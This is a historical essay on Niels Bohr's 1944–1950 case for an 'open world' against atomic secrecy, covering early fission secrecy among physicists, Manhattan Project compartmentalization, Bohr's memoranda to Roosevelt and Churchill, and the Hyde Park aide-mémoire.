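# Niels Bohr's open world proposal and the case that openness is safer than atomic secrecy

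## Atomic secrecy and Niels Bohr before 1944

Niels Bohr (1885–1962) was a Danish physicist who won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics for his theory of the atom. Between 1944 and 1950 he tried to persuade the American and British governments, first in private memoranda and later in an open letter to the United Nations, that keeping the atomic bomb secret would start an arms race. He proposed instead an "open world", in which nations would give one another access to their science, industry and military preparations as a condition of common security. Neither government took his advice. In 1946 the United States made nearly all knowledge of atomic energy secret by law, as "Restricted Data", and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

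The secrecy that Bohr argued against was only a few years old, and it began among his own colleagues.

### Fission and fissile material

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium atom, the nucleus can split into two lighter ones. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered this process, called fission, in Berlin in December 1938. *The Atomic Bomb* (Nagamiya, 2026) estimates that each fission releases nearly a hundred million times as much energy as burning a molecule of paper. Each fission also releases about 2.5 new neutrons on average. If those neutrons split other nuclei, the number of fissions multiplies with each generation in a chain reaction.

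Most uranium cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. The isotope that splits readily, uranium-235, makes up about 0.7 per cent of the natural metal, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. A bomb therefore needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain the reaction. One way to get it is to remove most of the uranium-238, which is slow and expensive because the two isotopes are chemically the same and differ in weight by only about one per cent. The other is to make plutonium, a new element that forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a reactor.

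The theory of the bomb came much faster than the material. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated in a memorandum that a few kilograms of nearly pure uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. Their figure was too low, but the idea was right. Producing the material took five more years, an enrichment complex at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State. In 1945, Nagamiya writes, the Americans still had only about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, so little that they used the uranium bomb in war without testing it first. Keeping physics papers secret therefore protects the part of the work that a capable rival can most easily do for itself.

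### Physicists begin to withhold results

Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who built the first reactor, later remarked that "secrecy was not started by generals" but by physicists, mainly Leo Szilard. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal paper that quotes the remark in a footnote, treats the atomic secrecy law that followed as a precedent for classifying AI research.

Szilard was a Hungarian refugee who had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933 and had persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used the participants' papers to reconstruct what Szilard did next. News of fission reached New York in January 1939 on the same ship as Bohr. Szilard went to Fermi, then at Columbia University, and asked for silence. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi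 thought this meant playing down a chain reaction because it would probably never happen, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that it would.

By mid-March the Columbia group had measured about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. On 15 March German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and a few other émigrés then proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, so that the date of receipt would settle who had been first, but that editors delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately. Fermi disliked the plan but agreed to go with the majority, and leading British physicists also agreed to it.

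Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, and he thought it would be difficult if not impossible to keep important results from military experts, since the subject was already public. He went along with the secrecy anyway, and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to hold back any results until it had consulted him. He already believed that secrets of this kind could not be kept, but his objection was practical and did not yet amount to the political case he made five years later.

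The scheme failed in Paris, where Frédéric Joliot led the only other team then making the same measurement. In early April he cabled that he favored publication. The official American history, Henry DeWolf Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (1945), attributed the refusal to a single letter in an American journal. Weart found other reasons as well. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as he could tell, two refugees were promoting on their own. If others published first, he might lose the money he needed to develop nuclear power. He also expected copies of the papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union whatever anyone agreed.

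On 22 April 1939, *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The number was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. One paper in an open journal thus helped to start official research in two countries that were at war with each other by September. This counts against the view that open publication is always safer. But it is unclear how long withholding the estimate would have delayed the research, since the French had already announced in March that fission releases some neutrons, and German physicists could have counted them too.

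Physicists gradually adopted secrecy anyway. In February 1940 Szilard withheld a long paper on how a reactor might work. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that uranium-238 in a reactor would turn into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing it. On 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of that process but had not recognized its relevance to bombs. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, was already writing to journal editors to propose that a committee of scientists review fission papers before publication, and within weeks the committee had stopped publication of sensitive American fission research. The scheme was voluntary and the government had no part in it. The *Physical Review* printed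 the withheld papers in 1946 (APS News, 2024).

Withholding papers also revealed information. Quist notes in *Security Classification of Information* that a Soviet specialist saw how few American papers on the atomic nucleus appeared in 1940 and 1941 and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

### What the graphite result cost Germany

The most famous withheld result concerned graphite. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The two practical candidates were heavy water, which was very scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. In April 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and got a low value, 3.0 millibarns (a unit for how likely a nucleus is to capture a passing neutron). Szilard asked Fermi not to publish it. Fermi lost his temper, but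 George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, sided with Szilard.

Nine months later in Heidelberg, Walther Bothe measured 7.5 millibarns. The Germans gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, but they never had enough of it. Weart thought that publishing the American value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Quist largely agreed, and Mark and Scher quote Quist's account without qualification. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor experiments, also traces Germany's dependence on Norwegian heavy water to Bothe's measurement.

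More recent work makes a large effect doubtful. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, re-examined the German reports and simulated Bothe's experiment with modern data. Bothe, like Fermi, had used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, which inflated Bothe's result by about a fifth. But his graphite was also impure. It contained about seven parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons, more than any graphite Fermi's group considered. Fermi's low figure was almost certainly a mistake as well, and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9.

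Two details in the German reports are strong evidence against the older story. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist on the German project, had predicted a value of 3 millibarns in 1939, so Fermi's paper would have given the Germans a number they already had. They also found the boron without American help, and Wilhelm Hanle reported it in April 1941. The German army acknowledged his finding in its review of February 1942 but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. The Americans were able to make it because they came across an unusually clean petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and could commandeer a manufacturer to process it. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steelworks were short of coke of any kind.

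On this evidence, the silence about graphite probably did Germany little harm. A published American value might have led Bothe to look for boron some months sooner and kept graphite under discussion for longer, but Germany would still have lacked the coke it needed.

### How the Manhattan Project divided knowledge

The United States government took over the uranium work in June 1940 through the National Defense Research Committee, a body of civilian scientists and administrators. Quist shows that these civilians adopted compartmentalization, the practice of telling people only what their own task requires, before the army did, though historians usually credit the army with it. They apparently did so to convince the armed services that professors could keep secrets. The army took charge in 1942, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project that built the bomb, enforced the practice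 strictly. Under his rules, a person had to need a piece of information to do the job, and could then have only as much of it as the job required.

The Smyth Report was news to many of the people who had worked on the bomb. *Loose Talk* (Shapin 2021), a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, repeats Wellerstein's guess that perhaps 1 per cent of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that they were making an atomic weapon. Groves counted seven congressmen who had been officially told. The main exception to this secrecy was the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that scientists had to talk across specialities if Groves wanted progress, and he held regular colloquia for the heads of the research divisions.

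Szilard himself became one of the system's harshest critics. He told a Senate committee in December 1945 that compartments had kept American physicists from realizing, in the autumn of 1940, that they could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. The British, who had not divided their scientists in this way, did realize it and told Washington in the middle of 1941. Szilard believed that without compartments the United States would have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. That is a large claim to base on one missed inference, and he had a grievance, but some delay seems likely. Quist records that the chairman of the American uranium committee failed to pass on an early draft of the British report. A better-known story, that only a chance visit from a Los Alamos scientist saved an Oak Ridge plant from a nuclear accident, is weaker evidence against compartments, because later measurements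 showed that the plant's original equipment would have been safe.

Groves meant to keep the knowledge from every other nation, including the Soviet Union, which was an ally. The system did poorly at keeping it from the Soviets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came over with the British team, gave them a great deal of information about the bomb's design.

### Bohr up to the London briefing

Bohr was used to open scientific exchange. His Institute for Theoretical Physics opened in Copenhagen in 1921, and Finn Aaserud describes in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* how Bohr made it a centre for international cooperation, with physicists visiting from many countries. After Hitler came to power in 1933, Bohr used it as a refuge for young Jewish physicists from Germany until he could help them find posts elsewhere.

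In 1934 Bohr made his first visit to the Soviet Union and told the newspaper *Izvestia* that science must have a sense of community that other fields might not be able to create. A few months later the Soviet authorities stopped Peter Kapitza, a Russian physicist who had worked in Cambridge for thirteen years, from returning there after his summer holiday. Ernest Rutherford, Bohr's old teacher, asked him to sign a joint protest. Bohr thought it would offend Moscow and recommended a personal appeal from a single scientist the Russians respected. Four years later, when the physicist Lev Landau disappeared, Bohr wrote to Stalin. He therefore already favored private appeals to leaders before he approached Roosevelt and Churchill.

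Bohr stayed in Denmark after Germany invaded in April 1940. Shortly before the invasion, he had said in lectures that nobody could build an atomic bomb in the foreseeable future. He and John Wheeler had identified uranium-235 as the isotope that splits in 1939, but hardly anyone then took seriously the idea of separating it in quantity. When the British secretly invited him to join their scientific work in early 1943, he declined because he still thought a bomb was impractical.

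In late September 1943 Bohr had to flee, and like thousands of other Danes of Jewish descent he escaped to Sweden, crossing at night in a small boat. This time he accepted the British invitation, and an unarmed Mosquito bomber carried him to Britain in its bomb bay. Oppenheimer, writing from memory in The New York Review of Books in 1964, said that the air force's headgear did not fit Bohr's large head and that Bohr was unconscious on the flight.

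In London the physicist James Chadwick told Bohr about Oak Ridge, Hanford and the secret laboratory in New Mexico. The American plants seemed to him "completely fantastic", in Oppenheimer's words. Aaserud writes that Bohr was convinced at once that a bomb might be only months away. Bohr agreed to join the British team and began talking to Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British project, about what the weapon would do to the world after the war.

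### Four kinds of openness

Bohr and most people who cite him have used the idea of openness broadly, to cover at least four things. A government can grant any of them while refusing the others.

Disclosure of existence means telling other governments that a weapon project exists, without giving its technical details. Harry Truman made a minimal disclosure of this kind at the Potsdam conference in July 1945, when he remarked to Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon and was thinking of using it against Japan. Shapin suggests that Stalin took the news calmly because he already knew from Fuchs.

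Open science means publishing research results for anyone to read. Joliot's paper of April 1939, for example, gave physicists around the world the same figure for the neutrons released per uranium fission, but no information about what any government intended to do with it.

This report uses the separate term "open installations" for letting outsiders see or inspect plants, laboratories and military sites. British and American officers surveyed the Siemens graphite furnaces at Meitingen in Bavaria in late 1945, and Park and colleagues could draw on what the officers learned about wartime coke and furnace temperatures. Siemens's scientific offices in Berlin fell under Soviet occupation, and firm data on the graphite is still scarce. The officers could inspect Meitingen because Germany had been defeated, but Bohr needed undefeated countries to accept such visits voluntarily.

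The broadest form of openness is an open society, with free travel, free discussion and access to information about life in every country. Kapitza was free to travel for thirteen years, working in Cambridge and going home each summer, until the Soviet authorities stopped him from leaving in 1934. He still could not leave at the end of 1939, yet by Weart's account physicists in the Soviet Union could then still publish on fission with scarcely any hindrance.

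## What Bohr argued in 1944 and 1945

Bohr spent the first weeks of 1944 at Los Alamos and then wrote to Anderson about the progress of the work and what it would mean after the war. Aaserud shows that this letter already contained Bohr's main idea, that the bomb would make a new approach to relations between countries necessary and that the urgent need for confidence should also make such an approach easier. Bohr repeated this almost word for word in an eight-page memorandum for Roosevelt dated 3 July 1944, and he extended the argument in a second memorandum of 24 March 1945. He made long passages of both public in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950), but left out a survey of the science and some remarks that he thought had lost their interest.

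Bohr's English is roundabout. Oppenheimer said in a 1964 lecture at Los Alamos, which Meade (2023) edited as *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, that even very wise men could fail to see what Bohr was talking about. Put plainly, the argument of the two memoranda runs like this:

1. The American and British lead is temporary, because fissile material will become easier to produce.
2. The usual kinds of arms control will not stop countries from preparing a race in secret.
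3. Preventing such a race requires countries to exchange scientific information and to open their industry and military preparations to one another.
4. No country will agree to that unless all of them get a guarantee of common security in return.
5. The danger threatens every country, so it should make them willing to deal with one another in a way they never have before.

### A temporary lead

Bohr based his forecast about production on what he had learned in America. The project was immense, but he told Roosevelt that it was much smaller than one might have expected, and that the work kept revealing ways to make the materials more easily and strengthen their effects. Bohr (1944) had made the same point to the Prime Minister on 22 May in *Bohr Letter to Churchill*. By March 1945 he thought that simpler methods might arrive "within the very near future" and put enormous destructive power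 within reach of any nation with a large industry. His remarks about stronger effects were probably a discreet reference to the hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to set off nuclear fusion. Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr knew of the possibility and alluded to it in writing to Roosevelt, Churchill and Anderson.

In a letter to Roosevelt of 7 September 1944, Bohr gave further reasons, unrelated to the cost of production. He wrote that physicists all over the world had understood the principles in outline before the war. Several countries had begun preparations, he said, and any leaked news of American success had probably made them try harder. Once Germany was defeated, its expertise would presumably be equally available to all the great victorious nations. A Soviet physics journal printed the letter's English text in *On the fortieth anniversary of the victory of the Soviet people*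 (1985).

Bohr still held this view after Hiroshima. In November 1945 the British diplomat Roger Makins reported to Groves that Bohr could not understand the fuss in the press about atomic "secrets". According to the report, quoted in *What Bohr told Beria* (Wellerstein, 2012), Bohr thought that the Soviet government already knew everything essential and that America's only advantage was in production and experience of it.

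The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, so Bohr was right that the lead would not last. The test is weaker evidence for his reasons, because Soviet physicists had information from Fuchs and it is hard to say how much longer they would have taken without it. Oppenheimer, looking back in 1964, also thought that production had not become as easy as Bohr expected. These doubts matter less because Bohr's argument only requires that the lead end at some point. But a government deciding how much to concede for an agreement would want to know whether it was giving up four years of advantage or twenty, and Bohr offered no estimate.

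Bohr argued to Roosevelt that without timely agreement on control, "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". This comparison of an arms race with an agreement gave Roosevelt a good reason to seek an agreement, but it did not show whether he could get one.

### Openness in exchange for security

In the July memorandum, Bohr asserted that customary measures would fail, but he gave little explanation. He probably expected atomic energy to transform industry and transport, so that nobody would accept a complete ban on the materials. Many countries would then own plants and substances that could be used for either energy or bombs. Their neighbors would have little reason to trust a promise not to build bombs if they could not inspect those plants.

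So Bohr asked for access, writing in July 1944 of "openness about industrial efforts including military preparations". In March 1945 he was more specific and called for both open science and open installations. Everyone would need full information about scientific discoveries, and every major technical enterprise, civilian or military, would have to be open to international control. In the March memorandum, Bohr presented open societies only as a hoped-for side effect, since he thought that free access to information for security would also help nations learn about life in one another's countries. He made open societies the center of his appeal only after the war.

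According to Oppenheimer, Bohr accepted that individuals had a right to privacy and that governments needed to do some of their work quietly. But Oppenheimer said Bohr was "quite absolute" that anything that might threaten the security of the world had to be open to the world.

Bohr acknowledged that countries would hardly consider such concessions unless all of them received a "compensating guarantee of common security" at the same time. He did not specify in the memoranda who would give this guarantee or what it would contain. The condition is also circular, because each country would have to feel secure before opening its plants but could not feel secure until the others had opened theirs.

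Bohr's solution was to negotiate everything together, because, he argued, the allies could judge one another's sincerity only by discussing what each would concede. The argument has some merit. A government that refuses to discuss any concession reveals a good deal about its plans, but agreeing to talk reveals much less, because a government can build bombs during years of talks. The published passages also don't mention that an inspector who can confirm that a factory makes no bombs can also report exactly where it is, a problem later negotiators could not avoid.

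### From shared danger to trust

Bohr's whole argument depends on the sentence he first wrote to Anderson, which makes two separate claims. The first is that the bomb makes a new relation between countries necessary, and the second is that it makes such a relation easier to reach. Someone who accepted the first claim but rejected the second would conclude that the world was in serious trouble.

Bohr certainly believed the second claim. Oppenheimer recalled that when Bohr arrived at Los Alamos, his first serious question was whether the bomb was really big enough. Bohr feared the weapon, so the question is strange unless he thought that only a very great danger would make governments change their habits. In November 1945 Bohr told a Soviet visitor that he would welcome a "super-bomb", because mankind would then probably see sooner that it needed to cooperate. The remark comes from a Soviet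 intelligence record, which Wellerstein quotes in an English translation from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. The exact wording is therefore uncertain, but the remark fits the rest of what Bohr was saying.

Bohr gave his reasons for the claim at different points in the memoranda. The allies had all declared that they wanted to cooperate after the war, and scientists from many countries had worked together before it. The problem was so new that governments might approach it without their usual prejudices, and success might then help settle older quarrels. Every country could also expect a share in the industrial benefits, so an agreement would offer more than relief from fear.

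These are reasons to hope, but none of them ensures that governments wanting to avoid a race will trust each other to avoid it. Two governments can both dread an arms race and still each build bombs, because the worst outcome for either is to hold back while the other does not. The more dangerous the weapons, the worse that outcome becomes. Bohr had seen this happen, and wrote in the 1950 letter that fear of being left behind had been a strong incentive for various countries to explore atomic weapons in secret. By his own account, the same fear that he expected to bring the allies together had started the secret projects.

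The events of 1939 also weaken Bohr's case. Szilard, Fermi and Joliot were scientists in friendly countries who could see the same danger, yet they could not agree even to delay some journal articles, partly because Joliot doubted that everyone would comply. Bohr's proposal required a much broader agreement between governments that trusted one another far less than these scientists did.

The memoranda are also unclear about whether trust comes before an agreement or after it. In July 1944 Bohr wrote that only a universal agreement "in true confidence" could prevent competition, but a little further on he described the project itself as a means of inspiring confidence. He probably meant that confidence would grow in stages, with a modest first approach making a slightly bolder one possible, which would explain why he cared so much about the first approach. This still leaves unexplained what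 would keep the process going after the first suspicion of cheating.

By 1950 Bohr conceded that the confidence he had hoped for had not appeared, and wrote that the lack of it "soon became evident" after the war. The danger alone had not been enough to create it. This does not refute his argument, since nobody had made the early approach he recommended.

### Why the approach had to come early

In July 1944 Bohr admitted that the middle of a war looked like a poor time for commitments of this kind. Germany and Japan were still strong, and the allies might well fall out over social and economic questions once they had won. He still argued for seeking the commitments immediately, because the alliance would be weaker later and waiting until the bomb was finished might waste the opportunity. Oppenheimer said that Bohr knew enough about the Soviet Union to be quite confident that the alliance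 would not survive the peace as things stood.

Bohr's argument about timing is best remembered for the reason he gave in his March 1945 memorandum. He wrote that if the Americans and British made an approach soon, it could come "in a spirit of friendly advice". If they waited, especially until other countries were well advanced with their own preparations, it might have "the appearance of an attempt at coercion", which no great nation would accept.

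Even if the wording of the proposal stayed the same, the position of the countries making it would change once the bomb existed. Before then, the leading powers would be offering to limit an advantage they had not yet used, but afterwards they would be asking another country to open its factories to them while they held a weapon that could destroy its cities. The Soviet government might reasonably read the later request as an ultimatum. By then it might also have a half-built bomb program of its own, with officials and scientists who had good reasons to finish it.

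Aaserud writes that Bohr wanted the Soviet Union to hear of the bomb before anyone used it, because he feared that a surprise would destroy all confidence between the allies at the end of the war. Bohr also hoped that when the public learned of the weapon, governments could announce at the same time that it had led them to cooperate. By March 1945 little time was left, because production schedules had largely fixed when the first bombs would be ready and the founding conference of the United Nations was about to open in San Francisco.

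This is the most persuasive part of the memoranda, but it has two problems. The first is that Bohr's friendly advice contained a warning. He thought the partners would almost certainly agree once they had had time to consider the consequences of refusing, and in the spring of 1945 those included facing American atomic bombs without any agreement. The second is that an early approach would have been less threatening than a late one, but perhaps not by as much as he supposed.

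The other problem comes from his letter of September 1944. If leaked news of American success had made other countries work harder, an official announcement could do the same. Telling Stalin early would therefore have helped if it led to an agreement, but otherwise it might have sped up an arms race. Bohr could reply that the news was already leaking, so the Soviet Union would get the same information anyway and silence would only give it a reason for distrust. That reply is stronger than Bohr could have known, because of what Fuchs was passing to the Soviet Union.

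### What he would have told the Soviet Union

Many people have believed that Bohr wanted to publish the secret of the bomb or give it to the Russians. The belief goes back to Roosevelt and Churchill. The note they initialed in September 1944, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), begins by rejecting a suggestion that "the world should be informed" about the project. The belief survives in reference works such as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a general history that describes Bohr as advocating "full publicity".

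In the version of his lectures published in The New York Review of Books, Oppenheimer explained that Bohr wanted Roosevelt, or someone with Roosevelt's authority, to talk privately to Stalin or someone with Stalin's. They would discuss the problems of the future and the need for an open world. The public would hear about the talks only if the two sides reached an understanding and the bomb worked.

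The March memorandum is even more cautious about how to begin. In the preliminary talks, Bohr wrote, it should be enough to ask what each partner's attitude would be if the well-known prospects of atomic physics came true on a scale that called for exceptional action. Taken literally, this question is hypothetical and doesn't even disclose that the project exists. A Soviet official would presumably have guessed why an American was asking, but the Americans could still have raised the subject without admitting anything, then decided how much to confirm after hearing the answer. The July memorandum adds that none of this need interfere with the project's immediate military purposes, so work on the bomb would have continued during the talks.

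After the war, Bohr acted consistently with his memoranda. On 14 and 16 November 1945 he received Yakov Terletsky, a Moscow physicist whom the Soviet secret police had sent to Copenhagen with 22 questions. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, had prepared the questions with his colleagues. Terletsky asked how many neutrons each fission releases in various isotopes of uranium and plutonium, the kind of number that Joliot's team had published in *Nature* in 1939. Bohr answered "More than 2 neutrons". When Terletsky asked for exact figures, Bohr declined and said the precise value did not matter. Wellerstein points out that it does matter, because calculating how much material a bomb requires depends on it, and that Bohr undoubtedly knew this.

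Wellerstein concludes that Bohr told Terletsky almost nothing that was not in the Smyth Report, which the American government had already published. He thinks Bohr was probably lying when he said he did not know which materials had gone into the bombs dropped on Japan. Bohr talked at length only when Terletsky asked about defenses against the bomb, and then he argued for international control. His caution may partly reflect promises of secrecy he had presumably made during the war, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that he wanted to give away bomb designs.

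Bohr wanted much atomic knowledge to become available to everyone eventually, since his control scheme included full access to scientific discoveries. He also wanted other countries to share in the industrial uses. But he opposed sharing either before there was an agreement. It is unclear from the published passages whether the "discoveries" would ever include the engineering of the bomb itself.

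### Inspectors, experts and scientific go-betweens

The proposals for control take up only a few paragraphs of the March 1945 memorandum, and Bohr meant them as a starting point. Scientists and engineers appointed by the governments concerned would work out the details. He also suggested a standing committee of experts attached to an international security organization. The committee would follow scientific and technical developments and recommend changes to the controls. On its advice, the organization would set the conditions under which countries could use atomic energy in industry, with safeguards to stop anyone from assembling the material into an explosive.

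The permanent committee is sensible and follows from Bohr's belief that the technology was only beginning. A treaty that listed the dangerous processes of 1945 would soon have been out of date.

Bohr's proposal depended on inspectors being able to detect a secret program, and he thought they could. He argued that making fissile material takes special efforts and that the material explodes only under unusual conditions, so control should be effective "provided only that the right of supervision is guaranteed". Anyone who had heard about the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford would have found this plausible, since a country could hardly hide plants of that size from visitors who were free to travel.

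But this claim is in tension with his forecast that production would soon become simpler. If bombs become easy enough to make that many countries can afford them, the plants may also become easier to hide. Bohr saw the difficulty and wrote that the special character of the work would remain "irrespective of technical refinements", but he gave no argument for this in the passages he published. Oppenheimer later judged that production had stayed harder than Bohr expected, which supports Bohr on this point but makes his forecast less urgent. The memoranda also leave out what would happen to a country that inspectors caught cheating, and what the United States would do with any bombs it had already made. American planners had to take up such questions in 1946 with little to go on.

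Bohr left the decisions to political leaders, and Oppenheimer noticed that he used the word "statesmen" repeatedly. But Bohr thought scientists could help before the statesmen committed themselves. Physicists in different countries knew one another from before the war, and in July 1944 he suggested that these friendships might provide a "preliminary and non-committal contact". In September he wrote that scientists could convey how much was at stake "with entire regard to security". A conversation between two old colleagues would bind neither government, and both would know enough physics to take the danger seriously.

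Bohr already had one such contact. In April 1944 he had received a letter from Kapitza inviting him to settle in the Soviet Union, and he concluded from it that the Russians were interested in practical nuclear problems. The British secret service helped him write a friendly refusal.

The go-betweens look like a weak part of the plan. A physicist in Moscow could not speak freely to a foreigner or leave the country without permission, as Kapitza's case had shown, so Bohr might have learned only what the Soviet government wanted him to hear. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, also saw an opportunity for espionage in the openness between scientists that Bohr thought would build trust. He told Stalin that a team, including Terletsky, was being sent to Bohr because Bohr was known to support international scientific exchange.

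### Complementarity

Several people who knew Bohr connected his politics with complementarity, his best-known idea among philosophers of physics. Wheeler wrote in *Niels Bohr, the man* (1985) that complementarity infused Bohr's work for an open world as well as his physics. Wheeler explained that an experimenter can measure an electron's position or its momentum, but setting up the apparatus for one measurement rules out making the other at the same time. Halvorson, in *Niels Bohr* (2025), describes complementarity more generally as the idea that descriptions which exclude each other may each be necessary for a full account of the phenomena, and argues that Bohr was less interested in the limits of knowledge than in the conditions under which a description has a clear meaning.

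Bohr thought that the bomb was both a threat and an opportunity, and that the threat produced the opportunity. This is an ordinary claim about causes, which can be judged without quantum theory. The threat and the opportunity are not complementary in the strict sense, because Bohr thought they existed together, whereas measuring position and momentum requires different experimental arrangements.

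Oppenheimer said in his lectures that Bohr saw in the problem an example of the complementarity between love and justice, which had occupied Bohr since his youth, but Oppenheimer did not explain how it applied to negotiations with Stalin. He also recalled that Bohr once jokingly described his proposed approach to the Soviet Union as "another experimental arrangement". The joke clarifies the argument, because in quantum physics what one can observe depends on the arrangement, and a result from one arrangement does not settle what another would show. By analogy, the Soviet government's behavior among secretive rivals need not predict how it would behave if its allies took it into their confidence. This answers critics who pointed to Stalin's record, but it also means that the only way to find out whether the approach would work is to try it.

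There is little documentary evidence for the connection. Bohr does not mention complementarity in the memoranda as he published them, in the rest of the 1950 letter, or in his wartime letters to Roosevelt and Churchill. The connection rests on the recollections of two friends, one speaking about twenty years after the events and the other about forty. They are credible witnesses to how Bohr thought. He applied complementarity to many subjects outside physics, and Wheeler says he wanted every child to learn it in secondary school. It therefore probably shaped how he saw the problem, but none of the steps he set out for Roosevelt depends on it.

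## How Churchill and Roosevelt responded, and who argued along similar lines

Bohr was an adviser to the British team with no official position, so he needed help from people who could reach Churchill and Roosevelt. Anderson and Lord Halifax, the British ambassador in Washington, both supported his ideas. According to Aaserud, they thought it was a bad time to back him officially and advised him privately instead. With their agreement, Bohr spoke to Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice he already knew who was close to Roosevelt. After Frankfurter indicated that he had heard of the bomb project, Bohr explained what he thought should happen after the war.

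Early in 1944 Frankfurter took these ideas to Roosevelt and reported that the President was impressed. Frankfurter encouraged Bohr to tell Churchill that Roosevelt wanted to discuss the matter with him, and Anderson and Halifax arranged for Bohr to travel to London. Churchill would therefore hear of Roosevelt's interest through an unofficial channel, since Bohr had no diplomatic role and Frankfurter, a judge, had no official knowledge of the project.

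### Kapitza's letter and the meeting with Churchill

Bohr received Kapitza's invitation in London in April. He and the British secret service agreed that it might be a veiled request to join a Soviet bomb project. They wrote a reply together in which Bohr regretted that he could not come at present and gave a cover story that his travels in Britain and America were preparation for scientific cooperation after the war. Bohr hoped that old friendships between physicists would help to open discussion of the bomb with Moscow, but he had to hide the subject from his friend Kapitza.

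Anderson had meanwhile asked Churchill to let more of the British government consider the bomb's future, and Churchill had disliked the idea. Lord Cherwell (the physicist Frederick Lindemann), Churchill's scientific adviser, and Sir Henry Dale, the President of the Royal Society, helped Bohr get an interview with Churchill. Dale warned Cherwell that Bohr's "philosophical vagueness of expression, and his inarticulate whisper" might keep a desperately busy Prime Minister from understanding him.

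Churchill and Bohr met on 16 May 1944, three weeks before the Normandy landings, and the meeting went very badly. Churchill spent much of it discussing other things with Cherwell, and Bohr could hardly speak. *Politics or physics?*, DeGroot's (2013) review of Graham Farmelo's book on Churchill and the bomb, quotes Churchill asking Cherwell whether Bohr was talking about politics or physics. Churchill added that the new bomb would just be bigger than the existing ones and involved "no difference in the principles of war".

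Six days later Bohr wrote to Churchill. He feared he had given the wrong impression of his conversation in Washington, and said he had never meant to comment on how the statesmen had arranged the joint project. Churchill had apparently taken the message as a criticism of his own agreement with Roosevelt, and Bohr's letter did little to correct this. Bohr briefly mentioned a possible competition and the problem of control, but he did not mention the Soviet Union or suggest that anyone approach it. He may never have told Churchill clearly what he was proposing.

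### Roosevelt's sympathy and the Hyde Park note

Roosevelt was much friendlier. He received Bohr on 26 August, after Frankfurter passed on the July memorandum, and promised to raise Bohr's ideas with Churchill when they met in Quebec the next month. Bohr was greatly encouraged. But in the lecture Meade edited, Oppenheimer said Bohr never quoted anything the President had told him, so it is hard to know how far Roosevelt committed himself. Kimball (2007), in *The Bomb and the Special Relationship*, repeats Eleanor Roosevelt's warning that her husband often left visitors thinking he had agreed with them when he had not.

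After Quebec, the two leaders went to Roosevelt's home at Hyde Park, in New York State, where they initialed a note about the bomb on 18 or 19 September. Roosevelt and Churchill (1944), in the *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire*, rejected the suggestion that they tell the world about the project in order to seek an international agreement. They agreed that their countries would continue to collaborate fully after Japan's defeat, and said they might use the bomb against the Japanese "after mature consideration". In the last paragraph they ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill wrote in a letter to Cherwell that Bohr ought to be confined, or at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

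Roosevelt and Churchill rejected a public announcement that, as Oppenheimer pointed out, Bohr had never asked for. This misunderstanding probably did not decide the outcome, because they also rejected the international agreement that the announcement was supposed to lead to and planned to keep developing the weapon together in peacetime. Bohr's proposal would have conflicted with that plan just as much if it had been explained more clearly.

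On 22 September Roosevelt summoned Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research office, to a meeting with Cherwell at the White House. In *Bush's Memo of Conference*, Bush (1944) recorded that the President was very disturbed about security. Roosevelt asked how much Bohr knew, whether anyone trusted him, and how Frankfurter had heard of the project. Bush and Cherwell both vouched for Bohr's importance as a physicist, and Bush described the care the Americans had taken to be sure of his discretion. Bush also listed what he believed were Bohr's ideas: immediate disclosure, use of the bomb as a threat against Germany, and a peace the British and Americans would maintain by controlling the weapon. The last was much closer to Churchill's policy than to Bohr's.

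The suspicion did not last. In a note that Atomic Archive reproduces as *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush reported that he and Groves saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet about the more secret matters. Cherwell, Anderson and others also defended him, but Bohr had lost his access to the President.

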